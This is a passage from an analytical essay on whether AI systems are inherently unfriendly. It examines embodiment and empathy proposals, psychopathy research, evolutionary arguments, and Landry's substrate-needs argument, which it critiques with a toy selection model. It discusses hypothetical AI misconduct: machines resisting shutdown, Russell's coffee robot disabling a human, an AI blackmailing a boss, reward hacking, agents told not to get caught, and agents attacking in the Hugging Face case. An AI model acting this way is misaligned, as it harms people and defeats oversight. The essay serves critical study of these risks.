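Damasio and his colleagues have spent years proposing ways to build machines that care, although they have done as much as almost anyone to connect feelings with living bodies.

Man and Damasio object that AI engineers treat intelligence as the ability to achieve goals without specifying whose goals they are. They argue that an intelligent agent in an unpredictable world should have its own overarching goal of staying in existence, as living things do. They propose robots made from soft materials that would regulate their internal states and have an equivalent of feelings. They hope such machines would care about what they do and work better in changing surroundings. But a machine can care about what it does without caring about people.

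In *Preventing antisocial robots*, a 2023 paper in *Science Robotics*, Leonardo Christov-Moore, Damasio, Man and several others argued that work on artificial empathy had focused on recognising emotions and acting out sympathy. They thought this work encouraged sociopathic behaviour in machines by neglecting affect. As a remedy, they proposed making AI artificially vulnerable.

The Princeton neuroscientist Michael Graziano reached a similar conclusion from a different theory. In *Without Consciousness, AIs Will Be Sociopaths*, a 2023 essay for *The Wall Street Journal*, he argued that consciousness is part of what makes people empathetic and sociable, and that machines without it would lack the means to behave that way. But he also believes that engineers could build consciousness. In his theory, consciousness is a simplified model that a brain makes of its own attention, and a computer could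 in principle make one too.

*Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?*, a University of Southern California article by Crable, suggests that AI agents may be "by their very nature sociopathic" because they feel nothing for others and, unlike human sociopaths, do not fear the consequences for themselves. It then describes Damasio's plan for correcting this, in which programmers would have an AI system treat certain internal variables as its health and try to keep them in balance. Undesired actions would upset the balance, and good actions would restore it.

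If machines were by nature unable to have feelings, as the claim requires, this plan could not work. It might fail anyway, because somebody has to decide which actions count as undesired and write a program that detects them. That makes the machine's "health" another kind of reward, so reward hacking is still possible.

Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, try to avoid this by deriving care for others from self-preservation. They imagine an agent that can suffer permanent damage and that, unless it makes an effort, drifts towards states from which it will never act again. To stay away from those states over a long period, it should keep as many options open as possible. This ability to bring about many different futures is called empowerment, and it falls to zero when the agent dies.

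They then give several reasons why such an agent would look after others. Partners who are alive and capable can do things that the agent can't do alone, so protecting their options also protects its own. An agent that has learned how hard some damage is to undo should also be wary of drastic steps. Taking the lid off a glass jar is easy to reverse, but smashing the jar is not, and many of the worst things an AI system could do to people would be similarly hard to undo.

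The first of these reasons holds only while people are useful to the agent. The machines in Butler's letter are kind to humans on the same condition, much as farmers looked after their plough horses until they could buy tractors. Christov-Moore and colleagues suggest a firmer basis for care, which is to couple the agent's internal balance to other people's distress. They cite research in which agents helped only when their drives were coupled in this way. But the care would then come mostly from the coupling, which designers could add without giving the machine a wish to survive.

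A machine with a survival drive may resist people who try to switch it off. Christov-Moore and colleagues acknowledge this risk, but they think powerful machines with no stake in the world may be more dangerous. They also think vulnerable machines might accept correction because they share some of our priorities. That hope is reasonable, but nobody has tested it on a powerful system. In Yoshida and Man's much simpler simulation, agents driven only by self-preservation did not help others, so it seems unwise to build the survival drive first and hope that concern for people will follow.

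In *Mammalian Value Systems*, Sarma and Hay (2016) informally divide human values into those shared with other mammals, human cognition, and several thousand years of social and cultural development. An AI system that learns what people value by watching them has to begin with a rough guess, and Sarma and Hay suggest that its designers base that guess on the mammalian part. A better first guess should let the system learn from fewer examples and make fewer harmful mistakes.

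Designers would still have to choose which mammalian values to include. Sarma and Hay's list of deeply rooted emotions includes love and playfulness, but also anger and territoriality. A machine with all of these emotions might be devoted to the people in its care and attack anyone else who came near them.

Sarma and Hay also warn against anthropomorphic bias, the assumption that any AI system will resemble a human. Picturing a machine as a human without kindness is an example of this bias. They distinguish it from anthropomorphic design, the deliberate building of a particular system to share important features with the human mind. They propose such design because they think machines will not have human values unless someone builds them in.

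Soft plastics are not alive, so Man and Damasio's interest in soft materials does not imply that a machine must be organic to have needs. *Need is All You Need* (2022) uses no soft body at all. It describes a classifier, a program that sorts its inputs into categories, whose own condition depends on the things it is sorting. Its designers gave it a kind of need without changing what it runs on, though it is doubtful that such a program has feelings.

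### Human psychopathy

Psychopathy is a personality disorder whose signs include shallow emotions, lack of remorse and a readiness to manipulate people. Psychopaths often understand others' feelings well but share very little of them. Yet their brains consist of living cells, and their bodies regulate temperature and blood sugar like anyone else's. This is awkward for the view that concern depends on feelings and feelings depend on a living body, because that view suggests that people with healthy bodies should care about others.

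Some psychopaths may have the capacity for affective empathy but seldom use it. Harma Meffert and colleagues (2013) scanned the brains of psychopathic offenders as they watched films of hands hurting or stroking each other. Regions that respond when a person is touched or hurt were less active than in other men. When the researchers asked the offenders to try to feel what the people in the films felt, most of the difference disappeared. This suggests that the offenders' brains can produce something like affective empathy but often don't, although brain activity is only indirect evidence of what anyone feels.

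Lack of empathy is also a surprisingly poor guide to who will be violent. *The (non)relation between empathy and aggression* (Vachon, Lynam and Johnson, 2014) combined the results of many earlier studies and found a correlation of −0.11, where 0 means no relation and −1 means that people with less empathy are always more aggressive. Squaring the correlation shows that about 1 per cent of the variation in aggression is associated with empathy.

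A comparison of tools for predicting violence also supports this. One part of the standard test for psychopathy, Robert Hare's Psychopathy Checklist, covers callousness, charm and manipulation, and another covers impulsiveness and a history of antisocial behaviour. *The efficacy of violence prediction* (Min Yang, Stephen Wong and Jeremy Coid, 2010) found that the part about callousness predicted men's violence no better than chance, while the part about impulsive and antisocial behaviour predicted it moderately well.

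These findings count against step 4, or at least against the idea that shared distress is the main thing that stops people from harming others. They also fit everyday experience. A nurse at the end of a double shift may feel nothing for her patient and still check the dose twice, because she was trained to and believes she should.

This evidence is a limited guide to machines. Many of the studies relied on people's ratings of their own empathy. They also compared people who had more empathy with people who had less, and hardly any participants had none. Callous people usually have other reasons to behave well, such as fear of prison or a need for other people's goodwill. A defender of the claim can argue that a powerful AI system would have no such reasons. That argument is about unchecked power rather than missing feelings, and it also applies to a dictator who fears nobody.

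Because psychopaths are rare, a defender can fairly say that a lack of affective empathy is unusual among humans but seems to be normal among today's machines. That would meet the argument's requirement that organic minds have much less of the harmful trait. The argument also requires that machines lack concern because of their material, yet the researchers who know most about the link between bodies and feelings are trying to build machines that have concern.

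### A machine with nothing to compete for

A lack of feelings can also be a reason to expect less hostility from a machine. People fight over land, money and status partly out of hunger, fear, ambition or jealousy, and a machine that has never felt any of these seems to have less reason to fight.

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argued in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 *Scientific American* article, that the wish to dominate is a product of human evolution and that intelligence alone does not create it. Yudkowsky had explained resentment in much the same way.

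*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) develops the idea much further. Like Damasio's theory, it starts from the fact that organisms must constantly maintain themselves. Natural selection favoured those that did this well, and they evolved internal mechanisms that steer them away from danger. For example, a bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry before its poison can kill the animal. Organisms also had to compete for food and mates, so many evolved a drive to acquire resources and keep rivals away from them. Heylighen argues that the human appetite for wealth and power comes from this history.

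A language model has no such history. If a data centre loses electricity, the model stops and does nothing to get the power back. Its goals come from its users. Developers and customers keep the systems they find useful, which favours systems that please people over ones that try to defeat them.

Heylighen also argues that language models pick up human values along with human knowledge. A model continues a text with words that are likely to come next, given what it has learned from human writing. It will probably continue "Killing innocent people is" with "wrong", and practically never with "a type of motor sport". If someone asks it for the best way to make paperclips, it will give a factory plan that does not list human bodies among the raw materials, because no ordinary text about factories would include them.

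This is a good answer to some of the older stories about AI. In Nick Bostrom's thought experiment, the machine that turns people into paperclips seems to know everything except what paperclips are for, which any child knows. But Heylighen's argument relies on an optimistic view of what people write. He considers it highly unlikely that the training texts contain plans for murder or theft, yet human writing is full of crime novels, war memoirs and court reports. A model that learns from all of it learns how villains talk as well as how decent people do. Roshni Lulla, a psychology researcher whom Crable interviewed, found that chatbots took on manipulative and callous personas with only a little prompting. When she prompted them to be extremely kind, they became only neutral.

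Pleasing people can be harmful too. Heylighen points to chatbots that encouraged users in delusions or suicidal thoughts by agreeing with whatever they said. He considers this a more realistic danger than a machine that wants to rule the world. He also accepts that a criminal can ask an AI system for help, and that a system trying to help an honest user may choose unethical means. In his example, a user is about to lose his job, and the system looks for material to blackmail his boss with.

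### Harm without ambition

In the blackmail example, the system has no ambition and nothing to gain, but the boss is in the way of its task. Sarma and Hay describe a household robot that correctly concludes that the family's pet is nutritious, and cooks it. The robot does this because its designers failed to tell it that families value pets for other reasons, not because it bears the pet any ill will.

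Heylighen could reply, almost certainly correctly, that a robot running on a modern language model would know not to cook the cat. But the problem can arise without ignorance, as Stuart Russell showed in an online debate with LeCun and Zador soon after their article appeared. He imagined a robot whose only reward is for fetching coffee, and a human who might switch it off on the way. Suppose the chance of this is one in a hundred and the robot can disable the human first. It will fetch the coffee 99 times in 100 if it leaves her alone, and every time if it disables her. The robot that gets the most reward therefore disables her, even if it understands exactly what it is doing to her and has no survival instinct. A later section examines the general thesis behind this example.

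LeCun answered that nobody sensible would give a powerful machine such an open-ended objective without adding safeguards. That may be true, but it is a claim about how people will build machines, and it does not follow from the fact that machines never evolved.

Heylighen also argues that a robot with one overriding goal could never cope with the real world. A chess player has about 30 possible moves at each turn, and a game lasts about 60 turns, so there are about 30⁶⁰, or 4 × 10⁸⁸, possible games. Nobody could check them all, and life offers far more possibilities than chess. An intelligent agent therefore needs some way to ignore nearly everything and attend to what matters. Animals do this with their many evolved values, and Heylighen thinks language models do it with values they absorb from text. He concludes that an agent intelligent enough to be dangerous would already have many values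 besides its main goal.

He is probably right that no useful agent works by checking every possibility. But the values that help an agent focus on what matters to its task need not give it a good sense of what is right. An experienced burglar knows to ignore the wallpaper and look for the alarm, but he need not respect the people who live in the house.

The Hugging Face attack is hard to reconcile with the more reassuring parts of Heylighen's argument. The agents had learned from human writing and, as far as anyone knows, had no evolved drive to dominate, yet they attacked. His account is a much better fit for a chatbot that answers a question and then stops than for agents that were rewarded in training for results and pursue a task together for hours.

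### What a missing body leaves open

Heylighen and the people who call AI sociopathic agree that today's machines are not alive, have no bodies to maintain and probably feel nothing. Those who call AI sociopathic conclude that nothing would stop a machine from harming people, while Heylighen concludes that nothing would make it want to. Both could be right about the same machine. A driverless lorry, for example, has neither pity nor ambition, and whether it runs anyone over depends on where its makers send it and what they have built it to brake for.

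Inferring either harm or safety from a machine's lack of a living body requires further assumptions, which don't follow from what the machine is made of. The inference to harm assumes that the machine will pursue something people obstruct and that its training will not prevent it from harming them. For safety, the assumptions are that developers will reward machines for being useful and that these rewards will not favour cheating or cruelty.

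Heylighen allows that something other than a biological organism might one day have feelings, and he ends with a warning about AI agents that can copy themselves. If the copies varied, selection for those that spread fastest could give them the competitive drives that he thinks present systems lack. They might then compete with humans for electricity, even though they would run on the same kind of chips as present systems.

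## Whether machines' physical needs must displace organic life

Forrest Landry's argument relies on the kind of selection Heylighen warned about, in which whatever spreads fastest becomes most common. Landry thinks this selection would operate in any machinery that could maintain itself without people and would eventually make the Earth uninhabitable, and that no amount of intelligence could stop it. If he is right, even a machine with perfect instructions and real concern for human welfare would eventually kill people.

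### Sharing a metabolism

Landry bases a theory of alignment on metabolism, the chemical processes by which an organism takes in matter and energy and uses them to keep itself going. He argues that an agent can pursue a goal only by acting, and acting takes energy, so any agent that lasts must get energy from its surroundings and spend some of it on its own upkeep. To stay aligned with people, it must do this in a way that still lets them get the energy they need. His conclusion, which he calls "the general theory of alignment convergence", is that two agents stay aligned only to the degree that they share a metabolism, and otherwise drift apart.

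According to Landry's theory, machines made of silicon and metal must diverge from humans because they use different chemical elements and energy sources. He proposed it in response to a critic who complained that he had only restated the familiar problem that an AI system will not care about people unless someone builds in that care. Landry answered that whatever a machine values at first, its upkeep determines what it does in the long run.

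The living world doesn't fit the theory very well. Wolves eat sheep even though the two have almost the same metabolism. Plants live on sunlight and carbon dioxide, which no animal could survive on, yet animals depend on plants for food and oxygen. Shared needs can even cause conflict. Charles Darwin argued in *On the Origin of Species* that the struggle for existence is usually fiercest between members of the same species, because they eat the same food and live in the same places.

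A more modest version of the theory is easier to defend. Agents with the same metabolism may fight over food, but they share an interest in keeping the planet fit to live on. Two armies at war both need air, so neither will try to get rid of it. Machines don't breathe, so they would lack this reason to keep the air breathable. Landry's main argument is about whether the Earth stays habitable, so it requires only this version.

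### The argument in nine steps

The clearest statement of the argument is *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, a summary by Will Petillo. He wrote it with Ellen's help and takes no position on whether the argument is true. It concerns a superintelligence, which he defines as an AI system powerful enough to shape world events and maintain itself. Paraphrased, its eight premises and conclusion are:

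1. No system can fully sense, model, predict and control its surroundings.
2. Machinery that repairs, upgrades or copies itself has effects that it cannot foresee.
3. As one of those effects, some of its parts will come to favour growth more than the system intended.
4. Natural selection favours these parts over parts that serve the system's original goals.
5. To protect its original goals from this selection, the system would need more control than any system can have.
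6. Parts that serve their own needs most efficiently therefore gradually replace the others.
7. The physical needs of silicon-based machines are incompatible with those of carbon-based life.
8. Self-sustaining machines have a competitive advantage over organic life.
9. The superintelligence therefore expands until it has destroyed all organic life as a side effect, whatever values it started with.

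The conclusion applies only to machinery that keeps running. In *How ‘Human-Human’ dynamics give way to ‘Human-AI’ and then ‘AI-AI’ dynamics*, a set of excerpts from his notes, Landry writes that if AGI comes to exist and continues to exist, environmental changes lethal to the whole human species will eventually follow. He also expects people to feel an overwhelming pull to keep such systems running.

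Hardly anyone disputes the first two premises. Sensors pick up noise, and every model of the world leaves something out. Petillo points out that a superintelligence could no more predict all the consequences of its actions than build a perpetual-motion machine. He adds that its errors would grow as it acted on more of the world and had more interacting parts. But these premises show only that control is never perfect, which is also true of a person driving a car.

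### Growth that nobody planned

Premises 3, 4 and 6 describe how growth could take over without any part of the machine wanting it. In *The convergent dynamic we missed*, Ellen starts with the fact that hardware wears out. To make its own replacement parts, a self-sufficient AI system would need to run mines, chemical plants, chip factories and assembly plants. Its parts would also vary, because new hardware is never quite identical to the old and software changes as it learns.

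Suppose two versions of a program control the robots in the system's copper mines, and one tends to open new shafts slightly earlier than necessary. Mines that run this version produce more copper, which goes into more circuit boards and more robots, many of which run the same version. Eventually most mines use it, although nobody planned this and neither version has the goal of spreading.

Ellen argues that substrate-needs convergence is driven by selection, not motives. He compares it to the evolution of feathers. Small dinosaurs had hair-like filaments on their front legs, which evolution gradually turned into feathers for gliding and then for flying, without any dinosaur planning it. He contrasts substrate-needs convergence with instrumental convergence, in which a system seeks resources because they would help with its goals.

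Selection needs a population, so Petillo treats a single superintelligence with no rivals as a population of components. He compares runaway growth among them to cancer, in which some cells of one body multiply at the expense of the rest. The immune system stops most would-be cancers, but a single one it misses can kill the person. He leaves open whether a superintelligence would be better or worse than a human body at controlling such growth.

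Ellen adds the example of toxoplasma, a single-celled parasite that infects a rat's brain and takes away its fear of the smell of cats, even though the rat is much more capable than the parasite. A cat eats the rat, and the parasite reproduces inside the cat. Ellen points out that the analogy is flawed because the parasite harms the rat, whereas a part that favours growth might help the AI system survive. This difference strengthens his argument, because the system would then have less reason to fight that part than a body has to fight a tumour.

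The fourth premise is less obvious than it sounds. Anything that makes more copies of itself does become more common, but a planned factory doesn't produce parts according to how well they spread. A car manufacturer makes as many bolts as its cars need. One critic of Ellen's essay similarly argued that intelligent engineering works much faster than selection, so a superintelligence could steer the world where it wanted before selection had much effect.

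Ellen replied that engineering is fast but incomplete. People designed the camera far more quickly than evolution produced the eye, and they avoided the eye's odd placement of light sensors behind other tissue. But a camera doesn't clean or heal itself. Evolution tests a design against everything that happens to it, including problems an engineer might not think of.

That is a good reason to expect engineers to miss things, but it does not show that what they miss will grow. A planner who counts the copper can notice that the mines are producing too much, even without knowing why.

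### Whether control can keep up

The whole argument therefore depends on the fifth premise, that the system would need more control than any system can have. Readers discussing Petillo's summary called this premise the main crux, and Ellen agreed. Petillo does not try to prove it.

A simple model helps to show what the premise requires. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Let p be the share of the system's parts that belong to a growth-seeking variant. In each generation of parts, new cases of the variant arise at rate u, existing cases spread with an advantage s over ordinary parts, and the system finds and removes them at rate c. As long as the variant is rare, its share changes in each generation by about

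Δp = u + (s − c)p.

If c is greater than s, the system removes the variant faster than it spreads, and its share settles where Δp is zero, at

p = u/(c − s).

If c is smaller than s, the variant keeps spreading. Suppose one part in a million turns into the variant each generation (u = 0.000001) and the variant has a 5 per cent advantage (s = 0.05).

| Removal rate c | What happens to the variant |
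|---|---|
| 0.25 | Its share settles at 0.000005, or five parts in a million |
| 0.03 | Its share reaches one half after about 460 generations |

The second result comes from solving 0.00005 × (e^(0.02t) − 1) = 0.5 for t. The equation treats the variant as rare throughout, so it only approximates the last part of the climb. If the system replaced every part it removed with an ordinary one, the variant would level off at 40 per cent, still a very large share. Ellen thinks machinery could reproduce its hardware in days to months. If a generation lasted one month, 460 generations would take about 38 years.

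The model shows that control does not have to be perfect. With c at 0.25, the system misses three quarters of the growth-seeking parts in every generation but still holds them at five in a million. The fifth premise therefore doesn't follow from the first two. To establish it, Landry would have to show that at least one dangerous variant must eventually spread faster than the system can remove it, however good the system is at finding such variants.

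Ellen argues that correction itself selects for variants that escape it, much as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. A system can remove only the variants it detects, so the others survive and multiply. Suppose only one growth-seeking part in a thousand is hard to detect, and the system removes these hidden parts at a rate of 0.03. They would arise at a rate of one in a billion and reach half of all parts after about 806 generations. Making them a thousand times rarer would delay that point by only about 345 generations, because they spread exponentially once they exist.

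Ellen also thinks the removal rate would fall over time. Checks use energy and slow growth, so parts of the system with weaker checks would expand faster. He compares the checks humans would build to a faulty immune system that kills healthy gut bacteria, and he expects selection to eliminate these checks.

Both arguments are serious, but neither shows that control must fail. A system could also improve its detectors, and evolution has produced similar improvements in animals. A large whale has perhaps a thousand times as many cells as a human but does not seem to get cancer a thousand times as often, presumably because large animals evolved better defences. Ellen could answer that whales evolved these defences because cancer kills whales, and that nothing would select for defences that protect only humans. That would be true if selection alone shaped the defences. But if designers built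 them in and they worked well enough from the start, the system could also find and remove variants with weaker checks.

Another defence is to stop variants from arising. The critic who preferred engineering to selection suggested checksums, short numbers calculated from a file that reveal whether a copy has changed. Many copies of the AI system could check one another's software and switch off any that had changed. A very small u only delays the variant in the equation, which allows fractions of a part, but a real system has only whole parts. If it had a billion parts and u were 10⁻³⁰, the first growth-seeking part would take about 10²¹ generations to appear. With monthly generations, that is billions of times the age of the universe.

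Ellen accepts that checksums can catch random changes to stored data, but he doubts that anything similar would catch a virus running on top of the software, a mistake in what a neural network has learned, or an unexpected interaction across an automated economy. He is right, because a machine that learns has to change, and a checksum can show that a program has changed but not whether the change was a useful lesson or the beginning of a problem. Its designers might let the machine learn about copper mining while keeping its goals and safety checks fixed. Nobody knows whether a machine built this way could maintain itself for centuries in a changing world.

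Petillo supports the fifth premise with a comparison from physics. The atoms in a box of gas move chaotically, but their movements average out, so the pressure is easy to predict. But when three bodies orbit one another, small errors in a prediction grow exponentially. Petillo asks which of these the world resembles, because the answer affects how detailed a superintelligence's model of the world would have to be for it to control the effects of its actions. He leaves the question open, but warns against assuming that the world is predictable on a large scale.

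But control does not always need accurate long-range prediction. A thermostat keeps a room at 20°C without a forecast of when someone will open a window. Engineers cannot calculate a space probe's path perfectly at launch, so they measure its position on the way and fire its thrusters to correct its course. This works when engineers can detect errors and correct them before they grow too large. Ellen's point about undetectable variants is therefore a better argument than unpredictability alone.

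### Whether anyone has proved it

Some supporters of the argument have called it provable. Landry has written out his reasoning in his own notation, and Ellen now prefers the term "formal reasoning" because readers took "proof" to mean a mathematical proof.

A post called *Formalize the Hashiness Model of AGI Uncontainability* recruited collaborators for a project that aimed to express the model mathematically, construct a proof, and draft one or more papers. Anders Sandberg, then a researcher at Oxford, took part and needed eight hours of conversation with Landry and Ellen to understand the model. A hash function turns a text into a short code, and changing a single letter changes the code completely. "Hashiness" refers to a similar difficulty in predicting what an AI system's outputs do to the world. If harmless and lethal outputs lie close together in no simple pattern, a control system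 simpler than the world around it may not be able to tell them apart.

Nobody seems to have published a full mathematical proof or a peer-reviewed version of the argument. When a reader asked for a link to the proof of the fifth premise, Ellen replied that readers first had to understand the shape of the argument, and he compared its unfamiliar reasoning to Gödel's incompleteness theorems. The comparison gives him little support, because Gödel published his proof in full in 1931 and other logicians could check it line by line.

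The lack of a proof does not make Landry wrong, and Petillo claims only that the argument is plausible. But *Substrate Needs Convergence* claims it is impossible in principle to build a self-sufficient machine ecosystem compatible with organic life, and that claim needs more support than a plausible account of what might go wrong.

### What machines need

The seventh premise, that the needs of machines and organic life are incompatible, depends most on what the machines are made of. The earlier premises hardly depend on the material, because human cells and departments in a large company also vary, multiply and sometimes escape control.

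Ellen's main example is temperature. Making chips involves melting silicon at over 1,400°C, while computers run best when they are very cold. Human bodies need to stay near room temperature throughout their lives. They would burn in a silicon furnace, and the water in their cells would freeze below 0°C. Ellen attributes the 1,400°C figure to silicon dioxide, the main ingredient of sand, but pure silicon is what melts at about that temperature (1,414°C).

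The example shows only that people cannot live inside a silicon furnace. Factory workers already stand a few metres from molten silicon. Ellen accepts that a system can measure and control temperature and pressure. He argues that machines would also need countless subtler conditions, that selection would push the environment towards them, and that no control system could track them all. He does not say what these conditions are, which makes this part of his argument very hard to test.

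A simpler defence of the seventh premise is based on heat. Almost all the energy that people or machines use ends up as heat. Humanity uses roughly 20 terawatts, and the Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. If energy use grew by 3 per cent a year, it would match the absorbed sunlight in just under 300 years, and the planet would be too hot for people well before then. Machines could tolerate more heat than people can, so their energy use could keep growing for longer.

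But an economy run entirely by humans would heat the planet just as much if it grew at this rate. Humans, however, would suffer from the heat and so have a reason to stop. Petillo considers this the core intuition behind the argument. People have some hope of not destroying the natural world because they depend on it, as societies that ruined their land learned when they collapsed. Machines that need no food or clean water would not have this reason to hold back.

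Ellen made a similar point when another critic observed that failures in chip factories do not build up until everyone inside is dead. Ellen argued that chip factories are fairly safe for people because people build, supply and work in them. If too many workers died, the rest would refuse to come in. A fully automated industry would lose this pressure towards safety, leaving only its control systems to protect anyone.

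This missing dependence does follow from what machines are made of, and it supports the claim that AI is inherently unfriendly better than badly written instructions or missing feelings do. Ellen accepts that the argument would apply to a limited extent or not at all if companies used bioengineered creatures instead of machines, a case discussed in a later section. But dependence doesn't reliably lead to protection. Humans depend on a stable climate and are warming it anyway. Dependence also isn't the only reason to protect something, since humans spend money on saving pandas, which nobody needs for food.

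The material also gives some support to the eighth premise, that machines would outcompete organic life. Ellen stresses that hardware is standardised, so a program that works on one chip will work on millions of others. Solar panels typically turn about 20 per cent of sunlight into electricity, while most crops store around 1 per cent of it, so machines could get far more energy from the same field. But a bacterium can copy itself in about an hour from little more than sugar and salts, while making a chip takes a global supply chain. For now, machines cannot reproduce without people. They would gain an advantage only once they could run that supply chain themselves, and that advantage would kill people only if machines' needs conflicted with ours.

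Landry estimates that selection among self-sufficient machines would cause extinction across the whole ecosystem in less than 500 years. By contrast, about 3.7 billion years passed between the first carbon-based life and the mass extinction that humans are beginning to cause. Ellen argues that machines would be so much faster because they could reuse functions that humans had already built, copy code almost instantly and replace their hardware far more quickly than people have children. He also expects machines to change the Earth more, because it is further from the conditions they would favour.

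The first three reasons explain why machines might evolve faster than animals, but they could support an estimate of 50 years as easily as one of 50,000. The fourth could imply slower evolution, because machines with more to change might need longer to change it. Ellen does not show how Landry reached the figure, so the figure is best treated as an informed guess.

### Other planets, other materials and sacred cows

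Several critics have asked why machines would need to stay on Earth when they could put most of their factories on other planets, where there is no air to corrode metal and nobody to poison. Ellen answered that a population does not make decisions, so this is like expecting an invasive species in Australia to decide to leave for another island. Some machines might go, but those that stayed could use the Earth's materials and existing infrastructure, and they would multiply.

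Ellen's answer holds up well if many machines compete. It holds up less well if a single superintelligence controls its own parts, because that system could decide to leave and remove any parts that stayed behind. The objection therefore depends on whether control can keep up with selection, which the existence of other planets does not settle.

Others expect machines to change what they need. *Rational Superautotrophic Diplomacy (SupraAD)* (2025) takes its name from autotrophs, organisms such as plants that make their own food. It suggests that an advanced AI system might give up fossil fuels and power grids for solar cells, nuclear fusion or artificial photosynthesis. The system might also avoid material shortages by using synthetic biology, or designs that can run on many materials. It would then have less reason to compete with people for coal or rare metals.

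But autotrophs can harm other organisms. Trees grow tall largely because they compete with one another for light. More than two billion years ago, bacteria that lived on sunlight filled the air with oxygen, which was poisonous to much of the life at the time. This is probably the best precedent for Landry's argument, since a new kind of metabolism changed the whole planet as a side effect. It also counts against his conclusion that nothing would survive. Organisms that cannot tolerate oxygen still live in mud and in animals' guts, and the ancestors of all animals took in oxygen-using bacteria that became part of their cells.

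That merger is an example of symbiosis, in which different organisms live closely together and often benefit each other. One critic suggested that humans and machines might do the same. Ellen replied that all past symbioses were between organic partners, and that humans would have nothing to offer machines, which would be stronger, think faster, and reproduce in factories where people could not survive. He expects even cyborgs, which are part human and part machine, to disappear because their organic parts would hold them back.

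Ellen is probably right that trade alone would not protect people from machines that could do everything better and more cheaply. A person's work can be worth something and still be worth less than the land needed to feed that person. But Ellen considers only what humans could sell. People look after elderly parents who can no longer work, and a machine that valued people could keep them alive even if that took resources it could use for something else. Landry answers that selection would gradually eliminate such values, which again assumes the fifth premise.

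The same critic asked why there are still cows in India. Many Hindus regard cows as sacred and refuse to eat them, although beef is nourishing and cows cannot defend themselves. He saw this as a more intelligent species holding back for a very long time despite a material incentive. He also asked why we should be able to toilet-train a child but not teach a civilisation of machines to keep off the Earth.

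Ellen gave several replies about the cows. Hinduism is only about 4,000 years old, which is short on the timescale of human evolution. Cows need almost the same environment as humans, so keeping land habitable for people also helps cows. Cows also provide milk, and some Indians do slaughter or export them. People who eat beef stop growing as adults, whereas machines that consumed the natural world could use it to keep expanding. Cattle can survive if some people break the rule, but Ellen believes nearly every machine would have to show restraint for humans to survive.

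Ellen's first reply is hard to reconcile with Landry's estimate. If selection among machines would cause extinction within 500 years, restraint that has lasted 4,000 years is reassuringly long. Ellen has a better case if we count generations, because 4,000 years is about 160 human generations, while 500 years would contain 6,000 generations of machine parts that lasted a month each. His last reply is stronger, because a small group that ignored the rule could do enormous harm if nobody stopped it. But human societies enforce rules as well as teaching them, and machines could too. The example of the cows therefore shows that restraint can last, but not that it would last among machines under much stronger pressure.

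Another objection is that if Landry's argument is sound, a superintelligence aligned with humans should understand it and shut itself down before it hurts anyone. Petillo thinks this might work for a system still confined to a laboratory. He fears that if the system had already spread across the world, a shutdown could make matters worse, because the parts that were hardest to switch off would keep running. His concern is a good reason to test such a system before releasing it, but it hardly shows that nobody could make it safe.

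### A similar worry without the silicon

The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks also thinks that natural selection could turn AI against people, but his argument does not depend on what machines are made of. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), he argues that selection will act on AI systems because they vary, pass on their traits and differ in how well they spread. He attributes the pressure mainly to competition between companies and between armed forces.

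He imagines companies giving AI agents goals, such as planning a marketing campaign, along with rules. A careful company tells its agent never to break the law, while a less careful one tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent can do everything the first can, and can also break the law when that is profitable, so it will usually earn more. Rivals then copy the less careful company or lose business. As agents prove useful, companies also stop checking their work and give them access to bank accounts and the power to hire and fire.

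Hendrycks concludes that the most influential agents will probably be selfish, meaning they pursue their own interests with little regard for humans. One responsible developer could not prevent this by building an altruistic agent, because less altruistic agents would outcompete it. This could also happen quickly, since agents can copy and modify their own code. He suggests that millions or even billions of generations of AI could pass within a human lifetime.

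Hendrycks's argument needs fewer unusual conditions than Landry's. It doesn't involve temperature or incompatible metabolisms, and it applies to agents that still depend on people for electricity and chips, so the problem could begin long before machines ran their own mines. People could also resist the tendency it describes. Hendrycks proposes designing agents' motivations carefully, constraining what they can do, and creating institutions that reward cooperation. In the earlier model, a fine for breaking the law would reduce the selfish variant's advantage, s, and better inspection would raise the removal rate, c.

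Selection does not always favour selfishness towards people. Humans bred dogs from wolves, and many dogs will now let a toddler pull their ears. Heylighen expects similar pressure on AI systems, because customers keep the ones they find useful. But dog owners could see which dogs bit people and chose which ones to breed. Hendrycks fears that companies will stop watching their agents and eventually let AI systems design the next generation, so people would no longer choose which systems to copy.

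Organic agents face the same pressure. If a factory owner saves money by dumping waste in a river and nobody fines him, his more scrupulous rivals may go out of business, even though they all need clean water to drink.

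## Whether a harmful failure must come eventually

Engineers who kept a powerful AI system safe for a hundred years would still have to keep it safe for as long as it ran after that. A system that runs and changes for ever has endless chances to fail, and nobody could correct a failure that killed everyone. On this argument, AI can end in disaster without any malice or unusual physical needs, because a small chance of disaster that never goes away is enough.

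### Safety and perpetual motion

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, compares lasting AI safety to a perpetual motion machine. He said in 2024 that an AI system keeps learning and rewriting its code. In his view, anyone who promises that each new version will be as safe as the last is promising a "perpetual safety device".

Remmelt Ellen developed the comparison in a 2025 essay, *Designing for perpetual control*. He imagines a "perpetual learning machine", which keeps running because it keeps changing itself in response to the world. Perhaps only a tiny fraction of the changes that would keep it running are safe for people, and Ellen asks whether it would eventually make an unsafe one. A perpetual motion machine stops because it loses energy to its surroundings. The learning machine would keep running, but he thinks it would gradually depart from the way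 its makers intended it to run.

Ellen accepts that no real machine will run for ever, since the universe will eventually run out of usable energy. He treats the perpetual learning machine as an idealisation, like the perfectly efficient engine that physicists use to work out the limits of real ones. He argues that the longer people want a machine to stay safe, the more their problem resembles the problem of controlling it for ever.

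The comparison omits the reason perpetual motion is impossible, which is that the machine would have to work without energy from outside. A learning machine can take in electricity, spare parts and new information, and use them to undo damage. Living things have done much the same for over three billion years, and some of their genes have changed very little in that time. Ellen accepts that engineers could build in ways to correct changes in the machine. He thinks these would fail because of "complex evolutionary dynamics", which is Landry's argument from selection again, so the comparison adds no new reason to expect failure.

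Even if few of the possible changes to a machine are safe, it won't necessarily become unsafe. Whether it does depends on how likely it is to go wrong in each period and how those chances add up. Only a tiny fraction of the ways to arrange a pile of bricks make a house, but a house can stand for centuries if people repair it.

### Adding up the hazards

The hazard in a period is the probability of a failure in that period, provided none has happened before. If p_t is the hazard in period t, the chance of never failing is the product

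(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)…,

or ∏(1 − p_t) for short.

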